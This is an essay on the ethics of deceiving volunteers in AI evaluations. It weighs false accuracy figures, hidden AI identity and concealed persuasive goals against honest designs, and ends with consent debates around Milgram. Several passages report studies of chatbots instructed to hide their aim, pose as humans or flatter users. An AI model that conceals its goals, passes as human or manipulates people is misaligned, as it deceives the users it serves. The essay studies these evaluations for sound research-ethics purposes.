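Rastogi and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first suggestion. In *The AI behind the curtain*, a critique informed by experimental economists' ban on deception, Collins (2026) objects that the researchers had "deliberately created the conditions for justified trust". If an AI is 85% accurate, someone who follows it against her own weak hunch is reasoning well, and the researchers have caused the error they attribute to her.

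A little probability shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*, a participant on her own is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree on a pass-or-fail question for which both answers were equally likely at the outset, the probability that the AI is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

Take a participant who is right 65% of the time. If the AI is 85% accurate, it will be right in about 75% of their disagreements, so she should defer to it. If it is 58.3% accurate, it will be right in only 43% of them, so she should keep her own answer. The false figure therefore makes the worse policy look better, and she could not discover this by reasoning carefully from what the researchers told her.

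Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap between 85% and 70.8% as realistic. A model's accuracy can drop on cases unlike those its developers tested, and users may keep trusting the old figure. This does happen, so it is worth studying how people respond to outdated accuracy claims. But these users have been misinformed, and the first remedy is to correct the figure rather than their reasoning.

The defence also explains little of the drop in accuracy that participants encountered. The advice was right on 21 of the 36 questions. Without the eight flipped predictions, it would have been right on 29, or 81%, which is close to what the researchers had promised, so most of the drop came from those flips rather than from unfamiliar students.

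Collins's objection undermines only part of the experiment. An AI that is 85% accurate is still wrong about one student in seven, and a participant can have strong evidence in a particular case. Rastogi and colleagues flipped the AI's predictions on questions where they expected people to know enough to disagree. Participants rejected 48% of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Everyone had heard the same false figure, so that figure alone cannot explain why extra time helped. The experiment is decent evidence that time reduces deference to a trusted AI, but weak evidence about how much people over-rely on an AI whose accuracy they know.

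Some studies give participants a false description of a model to test how the description affects them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each used one of six OpenAI or Anthropic models to produce images, a job-application message and humorous acronyms. A third of them read an accurate description of their model, a third read that it was a better model, and a third read that it was a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then had to pass a short check on the description, even if it was false.

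People who read the flattering description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. On the acronym task, the first group submitted work that was closer to the model's own wording. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on quality.

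The researchers suggest that advice studies tend to find something different because, when a participant's only decision is whether to accept a recommendation, anything that changes her trust changes her score "almost by definition". This supports Collins's objection, because an evaluator who inflates trust and then gives wrong advice can expect over-reliance to rise however participants reason.

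The researchers also offered $10 for the best submission on each task, and people with better models tended to produce better work. Because of the false descriptions, someone using a much weaker model could believe she was using GPT-5 and not know that she was less likely to win.

### Is a planted error a deception?

An error planted in AI advice can be as innocent as a misspelling planted in a proofreading test, where the test-takers know that somebody put it there. Whether it deceives participants depends on what the researchers led them to believe about how reliable the advice was and where it came from.

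Participants are not misled about a tool's reliability if the mix of good and bad advice they see is true to life. If a tool is wrong in one case in ten, and researchers plant similar errors in one case in ten, a participant who expects ordinary performance is correct. In the half of the Lahore trial that used flawed advice, doctors saw errors in half of their cases, although ChatGPT's unaltered advice on the same cases was sound. The warning from Jones and colleagues that advice "may not always be correct" could also mislead participants about reliability. It is true of an adviser that is wrong every time, but few readers would take it to mean that. Participants who had used such an adviser thought it about as likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them as that it had made honest errors.

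If participants are told that a recommendation came from ChatGPT-4o when a researcher has altered it, that claim is false, even if ChatGPT makes similar mistakes just as often. This matters to people who use ChatGPT at work. A doctor who believes she caught it missing a pulmonary embolism may trust it less with her next patient because of a mistake the researcher introduced.

Researchers can avoid falsely attributing errors to a model by reusing its real mistakes, provided they also disclose that they selected the cases. If they need to write the errors themselves, they can show participants a notice such as "We may have altered some of these recommendations." They would then be withholding only which advice is wrong, as an examiner withholds the answers to a test.

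## Would the results differ if participants were told the truth?

Researchers who deceive volunteers usually defend the deception by arguing that an honest study would not have worked. The necessity test makes that a requirement, so a lie can be justified only if no honest design could answer the same question. Even then, it may be wrong for other reasons.

How strict the test is depends on how researchers describe their question. Only a deceptive study can show how people respond to GPT-5 when they think it is another participant. But evaluators usually want to know whether a model is too persuasive to release, or whether a new version is more manipulative than the last, and an honest study may answer either question. The test should therefore start from the decision the result will inform. It also applies to each lie separately, since a study may have good reason to conceal the AI's goal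 but no reason to invent a charity.

### What the lie adds to the result

Suppose a study hides the fact that the persuader is an AI. Its result has two parts:

effect with identity hidden = effect with identity disclosed + *d*

A study that tells participants the truth measures the disclosed effect, so deception adds only *d*. This difference is zero if people respond the same way whoever they think is talking, and positive if they discount what an AI tells them. If it is positive, such a study understates the effect a disguised AI could have.

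Researchers can only estimate *d*, so they also need its confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. Suppose a developer would act differently only if the result changed by at least three points on a 100-point scale. If the interval for *d* runs from −1 to 2, an honest study is good enough. If it runs from 4 to 9, an honest study would miss something important. If it runs from −2 to 8, the data don't settle whether an honest study is good enough, even though a researcher could truthfully report "no significant difference".

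Even a large *d* doesn't always justify a lie. If the disclosed effect is already big enough to stop a release, the developer doesn't need to know that the hidden effect is bigger still. And if a developer is comparing models A and B, *d* cancels out:

(A + *d*) − (B + *d*) = A − B

This works only if concealment helps both models equally, which is doubtful if one of them sounds much more human.

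### A disguised campaign and a labelled assistant

The relevant effect depends on the threat being studied. In a covert influence campaign, someone runs AI accounts that pass as people, so the relevant effect is the one measured when participants don't know they are dealing with an AI. An openly labelled assistant might also steer its users towards a product or a political view, but they know it is an AI, so the relevant effect is the one measured with its identity disclosed. A study of this second threat that hides the AI's identity deceives participants and also measures the wrong effect.

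The equation assumes that the AI writes the same messages in both cases, but a disguised AI has to write like a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a contest between AI and expert persuaders in which the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Limiting the AI to roughly human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. A study that presents a full-speed AI as human therefore measures a campaign that would be hard to run, because many targets would notice that they were talking to an AI.

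### Does it matter whether people know it is an AI?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, estimated *d* for written messages. They gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Messages labelled as human-written raised support by 1.04 points more than those labelled as AI-written (95% confidence interval −0.80 to 2.89).

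The title is a fair summary, but the interval is also consistent with a modest effect. At its upper end, the false label would add about 30% to the average effect. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the estimate rose to 1.82 points and fell just short of significance. They had also chosen policies on which few people hold firm views, to give a label the best chance of making a difference.

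Leaving out the label made even less difference. Participants who were told nothing about the author changed their views almost exactly as much as those who were told it was an AI. Of those told nothing, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

People in a live chat can usually tell that they are talking to an AI, even if nobody tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot in the last week of July, just before a European rule took effect requiring chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A prominent AI label changed the chatbot's effect by 0.06 points. But 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The experiment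 is good evidence that a label adds little to what people can already tell, but it can't show what would have happened if they had believed they were talking to a person.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tried to create that belief. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers described GPT-4o as an AI to some participants and as an "expert" to others. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and the description made no significant difference.

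This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers published no confidence interval for the difference between the descriptions. They did publish a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model fits the data than another, and it strongly favoured no effect. But they calculated it for the description and a change in the AI's writing style together, so it doesn't put a limit on *d*.

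The deception also failed with many people. Among participants who were told about an expert, 45% clearly described a human afterwards, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the lie affects only those who believe it, the average difference between the groups is the difference among believers multiplied by the share who believe. With that share between 45% and 79%, a true difference of 4 points among believers would show up as 1.8 to 3.2 points.

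The strongest evidence that identity matters comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They used much the same method on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with people who had negative views of the vaccine, but disguised the AI more carefully. Participants in the human-label group read that they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The AI made occasional spelling mistakes, replied after a delay and was available only in office hours. For ethical reasons, the researchers told it to admit it was an AI if anyone asked.

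Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and 13 points with the human label, a difference of 5.88 points (interval 2.58 to 9.17). The researchers had expected a larger drop with the AI label because they thought people would be less defensive with a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of that group, and had no reason to remove comparable people from the AI-label group. Including those 87 would shrink the difference to about 4 points if they changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to under 2 if they did not change their minds at all. An evaluator studying covert campaigns should want the figure that includes doubters, because some targets of a real campaign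 will have doubts too.

The table puts these estimates side by side. A positive *d* means that concealing the AI made it more persuasive.

| Study | Comparison | *d* (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human label or AI label | 1.0 | −0.8 to 2.9 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label or AI label | −0.1 | −2.0 to 1.7 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label or AI label | −0.1 | −2.1 to 2.0 (90% interval) |
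| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" or AI | Not significant | Not published |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human label or AI label | 5.9 | 2.6 to 9.2 |

On ordinary policy questions, then, calling the AI a human adds a few points at most and perhaps nothing. Evaluators who do it fail the necessity test unless their decision depends on a difference that small. The lie may add a lot on health questions. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when a subject matters to them personally, and that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative by the time of their study. If they are right about personal relevance, *d* could also be large for decisions about jobs or relationships.

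Evaluators can also use a published *d* to correct the result of an honest study. Suppose an openly labelled AI moves opinions by 12 points, give or take 2. Gallegos and colleagues estimate *d* at 1.04 points, give or take 1.85. Adding the two gives about 13 points for a disguised AI. The uncertainty is 2.7 points, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This answer is slightly less precise, but getting it deceives nobody new. Producing the estimate of *d* still required deceiving people, but deceiving a few hundred in one careful study could avoid deceiving many thousands later.

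The correction is reliable only to the extent that the two studies are similar. Gallegos and colleagues used logical, evidence-based messages, and they expect an AI label to weaken messages more when they sound personal and human.

### Feeling heard

The label matters more when researchers ask how people feel about a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who gave people replies written by humans or by an AI. People generally felt more supported by the AI's replies, but they felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. When the replies were labelled accurately, people felt equally heard whether a human or the AI had written them.

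An honest study could have shown whether an openly labelled AI makes people feel as heard as a person does, which is the practical question here. The researchers needed false labels only to find out why the two did equally well. They labelled replies as human or AI regardless of who wrote them, which let them separate the quality of the replies from the effect of the label.

Other researchers have found the same penalty. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote every reply, but people rated the replies with a human label as more empathetic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, advice with a human label scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for empathy and reliability than advice with an AI label, though it was no easier to understand.

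*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, mentions an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. These results are compatible with the ones on policy messages, because people can rate an AI's argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. An evaluator who wants to know whether users grow attached to a companion chatbot therefore cannot use an effect size from a study of opinions on drug imports.

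### Hiding the goal

Hiding an AI's aim can affect results far more than hiding that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to keep its aim secret. Opinions moved by 6.3 points in this group and 13.1 points in the group that saw only the label. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 6.83 points, with an interval from 4.40 to 9.26.

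Participants who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. The effect of secrecy may be larger than this experiment suggests, because even people who saw no disclosure had read that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that people resist an AI they think has a political slant. But disclosure doesn't always reduce an AI's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Warnings about the flattery changed how they saw the chatbot but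 not its influence on how right they felt or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. Perhaps people more readily resist an AI that argues with them than one that takes their side. The warnings were also less specific than a copy of the AI's instructions.

An evaluator studying covert persuasion therefore has a much better case for concealing the AI's goal than for concealing that it is an AI. That case supports leaving the goal unmentioned, but falsely telling participants that the assistant is neutral would need separate justification. Testing with full disclosure is still informative because it gives a minimum estimate of the AI's persuasiveness. If an AI moves opinions by six points after people have read its instructions, a developer already knows that it is persuasive.

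### Saying that the partner may be either

When researchers compare an AI with human persuaders, they can tell participants, "Your partner may be a person or an AI, and we will tell you which at the end." This is honest if participants have a realistic chance of getting either. If only one partner in a hundred is human, the statement is true but misleading, so the researchers should give the odds.

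The warning makes participants wary, as it would have in the romance-scam study, and they may still guess correctly who they are talking to. Researchers can make guessing harder by slowing the AI down and shortening its messages, but this weakens the AI they are trying to test. They could at least measure how well the concealment worked by asking participants at the end who they thought they were talking to.

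### Real money and real petitions

Evaluators can measure behaviour without inventing its consequences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first measured opinions, in contests that pitted AI against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI beat all of them, even when the debaters chose their topics, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The researchers then tested whether the AI's advantage extended to real donations.

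Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, were paid £140 an hour to compete against Claude Opus 4.6. The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants talked to either a canvasser or the model for about ten minutes, without being told which. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

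The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI by 21.3, compared with a control group that had a non-political conversation. The AI's lead was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The article's main text does not report what the researchers told participants afterwards about their partner.

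The researchers owed the 2,888 participants at most £2,888 in bonuses, whether or not anyone donated. Sending a donated pound to a real charity costs researchers no more than paying it to the participant. Google DeepMind's invented charities also drew on a guaranteed bonus, so they cannot be defended as a way to save money.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also recontacted participants in September 2026. In the opinion studies, 2,782 participants rated their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

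The immediate effect was nearly seven times the lasting one, and the 11-point gap between them is larger than any estimate of *d* in the table. Evaluators who want to measure an AI's lasting influence would learn more from a follow-up survey, which requires no deception, than from pretending that the AI is human.

The British petition study shows that researchers can also use real stakes to study political action. In its first experiment, with 8,000 participants, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950, the increase was 19.7 points. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

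The researchers also measured money and effort. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity. They also clicked a screen slightly more often to earn it extra donations, although this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

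One of the petitions, from the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition, so Google DeepMind could have found a real organisation on that side of the issue to receive donations. But the British researchers tested persuasion in only one direction, and a matching pair of real organisations is harder to find than a single one.

Studies with real stakes also have consequences outside the study. About four fifths of the responses in the petition study came from people assigned to a persuasive conversation, so the published effects imply roughly 2,400 signatures that the campaigns would not otherwise have received. The researchers instructed the AI to hide its aim and debriefed people only after they had signed. Researchers can limit this problem by choosing causes that few people would regret supporting, but the results then apply mainly to small, harmless acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt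 and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to higher-stakes choices such as vaccination.

### A working AI with its own mistakes

Reliance evaluators can avoid simulating an AI by building or borrowing a real one. Collins describes how Lai and colleagues built a neural network that classified Wikipedia comments and Reddit posts and highlighted the words behind each decision. Economists often use simple statistical models instead. If they need a weaker AI, they can withhold some of the data from the model. It then makes real mistakes, and participants have a fair chance of catching them because they have information the model lacks.

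This method gives researchers less control over when and how the AI fails. Simple statistical models also suit only some tasks, and on many of these they outperform people so easily that the best policy is always to follow them. Language models suit far more tasks, but Collins complains that experiments with ChatGPT are often out of date by the time they appear, whereas a simulated AI with a fixed error rate does not go out of date in the same way.

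Researchers can also look for wording that is true in every condition of an experiment. In another example from Collins, Logg and colleagues gave participants identical advice about a stranger's weight, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both statements were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. Collins is not convinced that this avoids deception, since "algorithm" suggests something more sophisticated. He is right about a later version of the experiment, where the "algorithm" supposedly used a written description to estimate how attractive one person would find another. Most readers today would picture software that had analysed the text, so this version would not count as an honest design.

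### Role play and simulated participants

In role play, participants know the situation is invented but act as if it were real. A volunteer might play a pensioner whose online friend has started to recommend an investment. Evaluators can study scams and medical decisions this way without deceiving or endangering anyone. But the volunteer has no savings or friendship at stake, so her choices show what she thinks such a person would do.

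Role play may still be good enough for comparing persuaders. In the policy game run by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, o3 beat the human persuaders whether or not the targets were playing a role. Role play is less suitable for estimating how many people would hand over money.

An evaluator who uses simulated participants deceives nobody. Simulated participants cannot show whether a real person would change her mind, but they can reduce the number of tests that need real people. An evaluator can try fifty sets of instructions on simulated users, discard those that produce nothing of interest, and recruit volunteers for the few that remain. If some of those tests still require deception, fewer people will be deceived.

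## Is it wrong to deceive a volunteer who comes to no harm?

Honest designs can replace many deceptive ones, but some evaluators will still need participants to believe something false. Suppose that in a carefully run study, a volunteer chats for seven minutes with an AI she believes is another participant. She receives her full payment, reads the debriefing and has forgotten the study by evening. The study did not harm her. If the researchers still wronged her, the usual explanation is that she never gave valid consent.

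### The consent argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers may involve a person in a study only if she gives informed consent.
2. Her consent is informed only if the researchers have disclosed the facts that would matter to her decision.
3. Researchers who deceive her hide such facts.

If all three are true, deceptive studies lack valid consent, and researchers should not run them even when they are harmless.

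The requirement of consent goes back to the Nuremberg Code, which was written in response to experiments on prisoners in German concentration camps and ruled out consent obtained through fraud or deceit. Clarke (1999), in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, points out that very different moral theories support the requirement. Kantians hold that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, as researchers do when a participant cannot make a rational choice about joining. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can argue that people usually know their own preferences better than researchers do and have more reason to satisfy them.

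Research doesn't always require consent. A researcher who counts how many passers-by stop to read a poster doesn't ask them first, and few people mind. But this exception doesn't cover someone researchers recruit, instruct and pay. It would be odd to ask for her agreement, mislead her about what she is agreeing to, and then argue that her agreement wasn't needed.

The disclosure requirement must have a limit, because researchers cannot know everything that would matter to each person. Um imagines a volunteer who hates pink and would have stayed away if she had known the laboratory walls were pink. The researcher was not dishonest in leaving this out, because hardly anyone would care. The Online Ethics Center quotes the Belmont Report, a US statement of research principles, which requires only "adequate information". But Um excuses only innocent omissions. A researcher who deliberately deceives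 people on the grounds that no reasonable person would mind has decided for them how much the truth should matter to them.

Clarke doubts that the participant herself has to be told what the deception is. A shopper can sensibly buy a new food without understanding its ingredients because she trusts the regulator that approved it. Similarly, a volunteer could send a trusted relative, whom Clarke calls Aunt Mabel, to learn exactly what the deception is and tell her whether the study is fine for someone like her. Clarke calls this indirect consent. It is a good reply to the view that a participant must know every relevant fact. But it does little to justify the usual deceptive study, because an ethics committee doesn't know the volunteer as Aunt Mabel does, and normally approves the study in her place instead of advising her. The volunteer also has to know that something is being kept from her,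 so indirect consent is a form of advance agreement to be deceived.

The argument's weakest premise is that deception hides facts that matter to the decision to take part. Someone who agreed to discuss facial recognition for £12 an hour might not care that the researchers were actually studying how she reacted to refusals. If so, the lie did not affect her consent, and the argument shows only that some deceptions are wrong.

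### Would she still have said yes?

The natural test is whether the participant would have joined if she had known the hidden fact. Um cites the research ethicists Wendler and Miller, who propose that committees consider allowing deception only about things that would not affect people's willingness to take part.

Whether volunteers say they would still have joined may depend on which fact the researchers ask about. A volunteer might have been willing to talk to an AI but unwilling to join if they had known the researchers would lie about it. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argue that concealing the use of deception can itself affect the decision to take part. For people who don't want to take part in a study run by researchers who lie to them, even a trivial lie hides an important fact, namely that the researchers are lying.

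The decision to accept a deception also belongs to the participant. Um considers a participant who turns out to object strongly to a deception that most people wouldn't mind. The researchers can't justify deceiving her by saying they reasonably predicted that she wouldn't mind, because she had the right to refuse for a poor reason or for none. If only 1% of participants shared her objection, a study of 10,000 people would still include about 100 who objected.

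Um goes further and argues that a lie can wrong someone even if she would have joined the study anyway. In Um's view, people have a right not to be deceived without good reason, which protects their interest in being in touch with reality. This right is separate from the right to make one's own choices. For example, a bank that misstates a customer's balance wrongs her even if she has no plans for the money.

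The example is less clear than it looks, because a bank balance could always matter later. A clearer case is one in which researchers falsely tell participants that the survey software took two years to write. That lie seems at most slightly wrong. Even a harmless lie needs a reason because of Um's right, but the consent test explains why researchers need a much better reason to lie about something that would have kept a person from taking part.

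### Milgram's experiment and Baumrind's objection

Psychologists have debated these questions mostly by discussing one experiment. The Psychologist, a British magazine for the profession, suggests that the experiment's legacy may have more to do with the deception used to produce its results than with the results themselves.

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he described as a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man met a second volunteer, who was really an accountant Milgram had trained for the part. They drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips had the word "Teacher" on them. The experimenter's team strapped the accountant into a chair in another room. The experimenter then told the real volunteer to give him an electric shock for every wrong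 answer, each stronger than the last.

The shock machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels running from "Slight Shock" past "Danger: Severe Shock." It was fake, but each teacher received one real 45-volt shock to convince him it was real. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. The experimenter had four set replies to a teacher's objections, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

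Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts, though Yale psychology students had predicted that only about one in a hundred would. The men rated the pain of the final shocks at 13.4 out of 14 on average, so the deception had worked. Many of them trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and the team halted one session because the teacher had a convulsive fit of nervous laughter. Afterwards, the staff interviewed each man, arranged a friendly reconciliation with the learner and tried to reduce any remaining tension.

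Baumrind (1964), in *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, objected that participants have a right to expect some concern for their welfare. She thought this seldom conflicts with a psychologist's aims if the psychologist considers participants' interests when planning the study. Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*, a textbook account, summarises her complaint as being about emotional stress, humiliation and lost dignity. According to The Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she began with the dilemma that researchers must sometimes balance their careers and scientific interests against the interests of the people they study.

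Milgram replied that he had not set out to cause stress, and that his results had disturbed people more than his methods had. He asked who would have objected "if everyone had broken off at 'slight shock'".

Milgram's question is clever because it separates distress from deception. In the study he imagines, nobody suffers, but every man is still told the same lies about the draw, the learner and the machine. If nobody objected to that study, it might suggest that people mind only the suffering, but it wouldn't show that the men had consented. The calmer study would lack consent just as the real one did, and the absence of distress would make this easier to miss.

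The reply is also weaker on distress than it first appears. Milgram could not foresee how the first men would react, but he kept running sessions after seeing their distress. He eventually sent a follow-up questionnaire to 800 participants.

Macmillan reports that 84% of Milgram's participants were glad to have taken part and only about 1% regretted it. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 44% were "very glad", and that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over. This is decent evidence that most participants did not resent what Milgram had done. But he posted the questionnaire with a report on why the deception had been necessary, so people read his defence before they answered. Being glad of an experience is also different from having agreed to it, since someone may be glad to have been through an ordeal he would have refused if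 asked.

Over the next two decades, Baumrind put more weight on the deception itself. She argued as a rule-utilitarian, judging acts by the general rules that would do the most good if people followed them, rather than by the results of each act. In her view, people can plan their lives only because others mostly tell the truth and keep their promises. If researchers may lie whenever a study seems valuable enough, they weaken a rule that is worth more than any one result. She added that deception works best on people who trust researchers, so the deceptions that succeed do the most damage. *Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, a 2013 appraisal, reports that she still held these objections fifty years on, above all to deception at the consent stage.

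Her argument is strong against researchers who approve their own lies. It is less decisive against a narrower rule, such as one that permits a lie only if an independent body has found no honest alternative and the researchers reveal the lie afterwards. Whether that rule would do more good than a ban depends partly on the factual question of how much the rule would reduce trust.

### Kelman and the power of the researcher

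Herbert Kelman, another social psychologist, was less sure that researchers could do without deception. In a 1967 article quoted by Hertwig and Ortmann, he accepted that many significant problems "probably cannot be investigated without the use of deception", at least with the methods of the day. But he was alarmed by how routine it had become and, according to The Psychologist, complained that colleagues treated it as a game of skill.

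In *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research*, Kelman (1972) traced the ethical problem to the researcher's power over the participant. The researcher sets up the situation and is the only one who knows its purpose. The participant lacks the information she would need to question it, and usually feels she has no right to. Kelman thought she was in one respect worse off than a patient. A doctor is supposed to serve the patient's interests, so the patient can appeal to them, but a researcher acts for science, which is supposed to matter more than any one participant.

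The more researchers control what a participant can find out, the less we can infer from her not objecting. They have a lot of control in online evaluations, where she never meets them and knows only what appears on her screen. Google DeepMind did not even allow its volunteers to look up the charities that were asking for their money.

### Weighing costs and benefits

The case for a harmless lie is that it barely affects the volunteer, while the study's results may keep a manipulative model away from millions of people who never volunteered. Those people also have a right not to be deceived. If deception is wrong, a small amount of it seems justified when it prevents a great deal more.

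Clarke doubts that researchers actually make this comparison, because he found no attempt to quantify the benefits of a deceptive study and weigh them against the burdens on participants. Instead, researchers emphasized the value of their work and played down the harm. Alan Elms, who had assisted Milgram, wrote that "the principal danger to the typical subject is boredom". Clarke also objects that the benefits go mainly to researchers and to science, while the burdens fall almost entirely on participants. Medical researchers may no longer override consent merely because the benefits to science would be large. A volunteer might agree that the benefits outweigh the burdens but still prefer that somebody else bear them.

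These are good reasons not to routinely let a favourable balance of benefits over harms replace consent. They don't show that benefits can never justify a lie, and Um accepts that they sometimes can, for example when a medical discovery is urgent. But the weighing should count only what the lie adds compared with an honest version of the study.

Even if the benefits justify a lie, the participant still has some grounds for complaint. In the same way, someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard does the right thing but still owes the owner for the broken window.

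### Consent she would have given

Another defence relies on hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would have given if researchers had been able to ask. Doctors treat unconscious patients on this basis. Asking participants about the deception beforehand would spoil the study, but if nearly all of them would accept a small deception, abandoning the study for lack of consent goes against their wishes.

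The comparison with the unconscious patient is weak. She cannot answer, whereas the researchers have decided not to ask a volunteer who can. Her treatment is also for her own benefit, while the study is for other people's. Clarke adds that autonomy means being the author of one's own actions, which is more than having one's preferences satisfied.

Researchers can describe the deception to people similar to the participants and ask whether they would accept it. Clarke objects that such a panel will miss unusual people. If 1% of people would refuse, a panel of 20 has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of them, while a study of 1,000 would recruit about ten.

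A panel's approval is not the participant's consent, but a panel is still useful because it can reveal a bad deception. If five of its 20 members say they would have refused, the hidden fact matters to many people, and the researchers should find another design.

### Approval after the fact

Researchers can also ask for approval after the study. This is better than ordinary consent in one respect, because by then the participant knows what happened and how it felt. She can let the researchers keep her data or tell them to delete it.

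This gives her some control over what happens next, but as Clarke points out, it doesn't change the fact that she took part in something she might have refused. Um argues more generally that after a debriefing, a participant can understand the deception, forgive it or put up with it, but can no longer decline to take part. Taking someone's money without permission is stealing rather than borrowing, even if the owner later turns out to be generous. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing to compensation for negligence, which may repair the damage without cancelling the violation.

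Um also thinks that researchers cannot make up for a planned deception with extra payment, thanks or an apology. Extra payment treats a wrong as if it had a price, which can be a further insult. Thanking the participant makes little sense if she did not know what she was volunteering for. An apology is insincere, because the researchers planned the lie and would tell it again.

The last of these claims seems too strong. A doctor who misses her daughter's recital to perform an emergency operation can mean her apology, even though she would do the same next time. She regrets that the right choice disappointed her daughter. Researchers could also mean their apology, but only if they had no honest way to get the result. If a real charity would have worked, for example, their apology for inventing one would be insincere.

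### Isn't everyone deceived all the time?

People tell polite lies, such as praising dull presents or telling nervous speakers that they did well. Clifford Nass, a professor of communication whom Miller and colleagues quote, observed that adults spend a lot of time teaching children to deceive and call it politeness. By everyday standards, a misleading label on a chat window is a very small deception, and it would be strange to expect researchers to be more honest than anyone else tries to be.

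Miller and colleagues reply that people usually justify everyday lies by their benefit to the person who hears them, such as a compliment that makes someone feel better. But researchers deceive participants for the benefit of science and society.

That reply doesn't cover every case. A buyer who says £200 is her absolute limit, when she would pay £250, is lying for her own benefit, and most people tolerate it because both sides of a haggle expect bluffing and can protect themselves. A research participant, by contrast, has no reason to expect bluffing in the instructions and, as Kelman showed, no independent way to check them. A consent form exists to tell her the truth about the study. Kelman thought the comparison with ordinary life counted against his profession, because researchers felt entitled to mislead participants in ways they would find unacceptable with other people.

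A related defence is that society has tacitly allowed researchers to deceive, much as it lets police stop drivers for breath tests. Clarke answers that professions gain such powers only with broad public acceptance, and usually with training in their use. He finds no sign of either for deceptive research. If the public had accepted it, Milgram's experiment would hardly have caused such an uproar.

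### Learning that one is easily led

Milgram's participants went home knowing that they would hurt a stranger if an experimenter told them to. Baumrind called such painful, unsought self-knowledge "inflicted insight". A persuasion evaluation can inflict a milder version. At the debriefing, a participant may learn that a chatbot talked her out of a view she had held for years, or into giving money to a charity that did not exist.

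Researchers who explain everything to the volunteer afterwards may humiliate her, but if they leave out the humiliating part, they continue to deceive her. Baumrind argued that researchers should not choose a design that leaves them only these two options.

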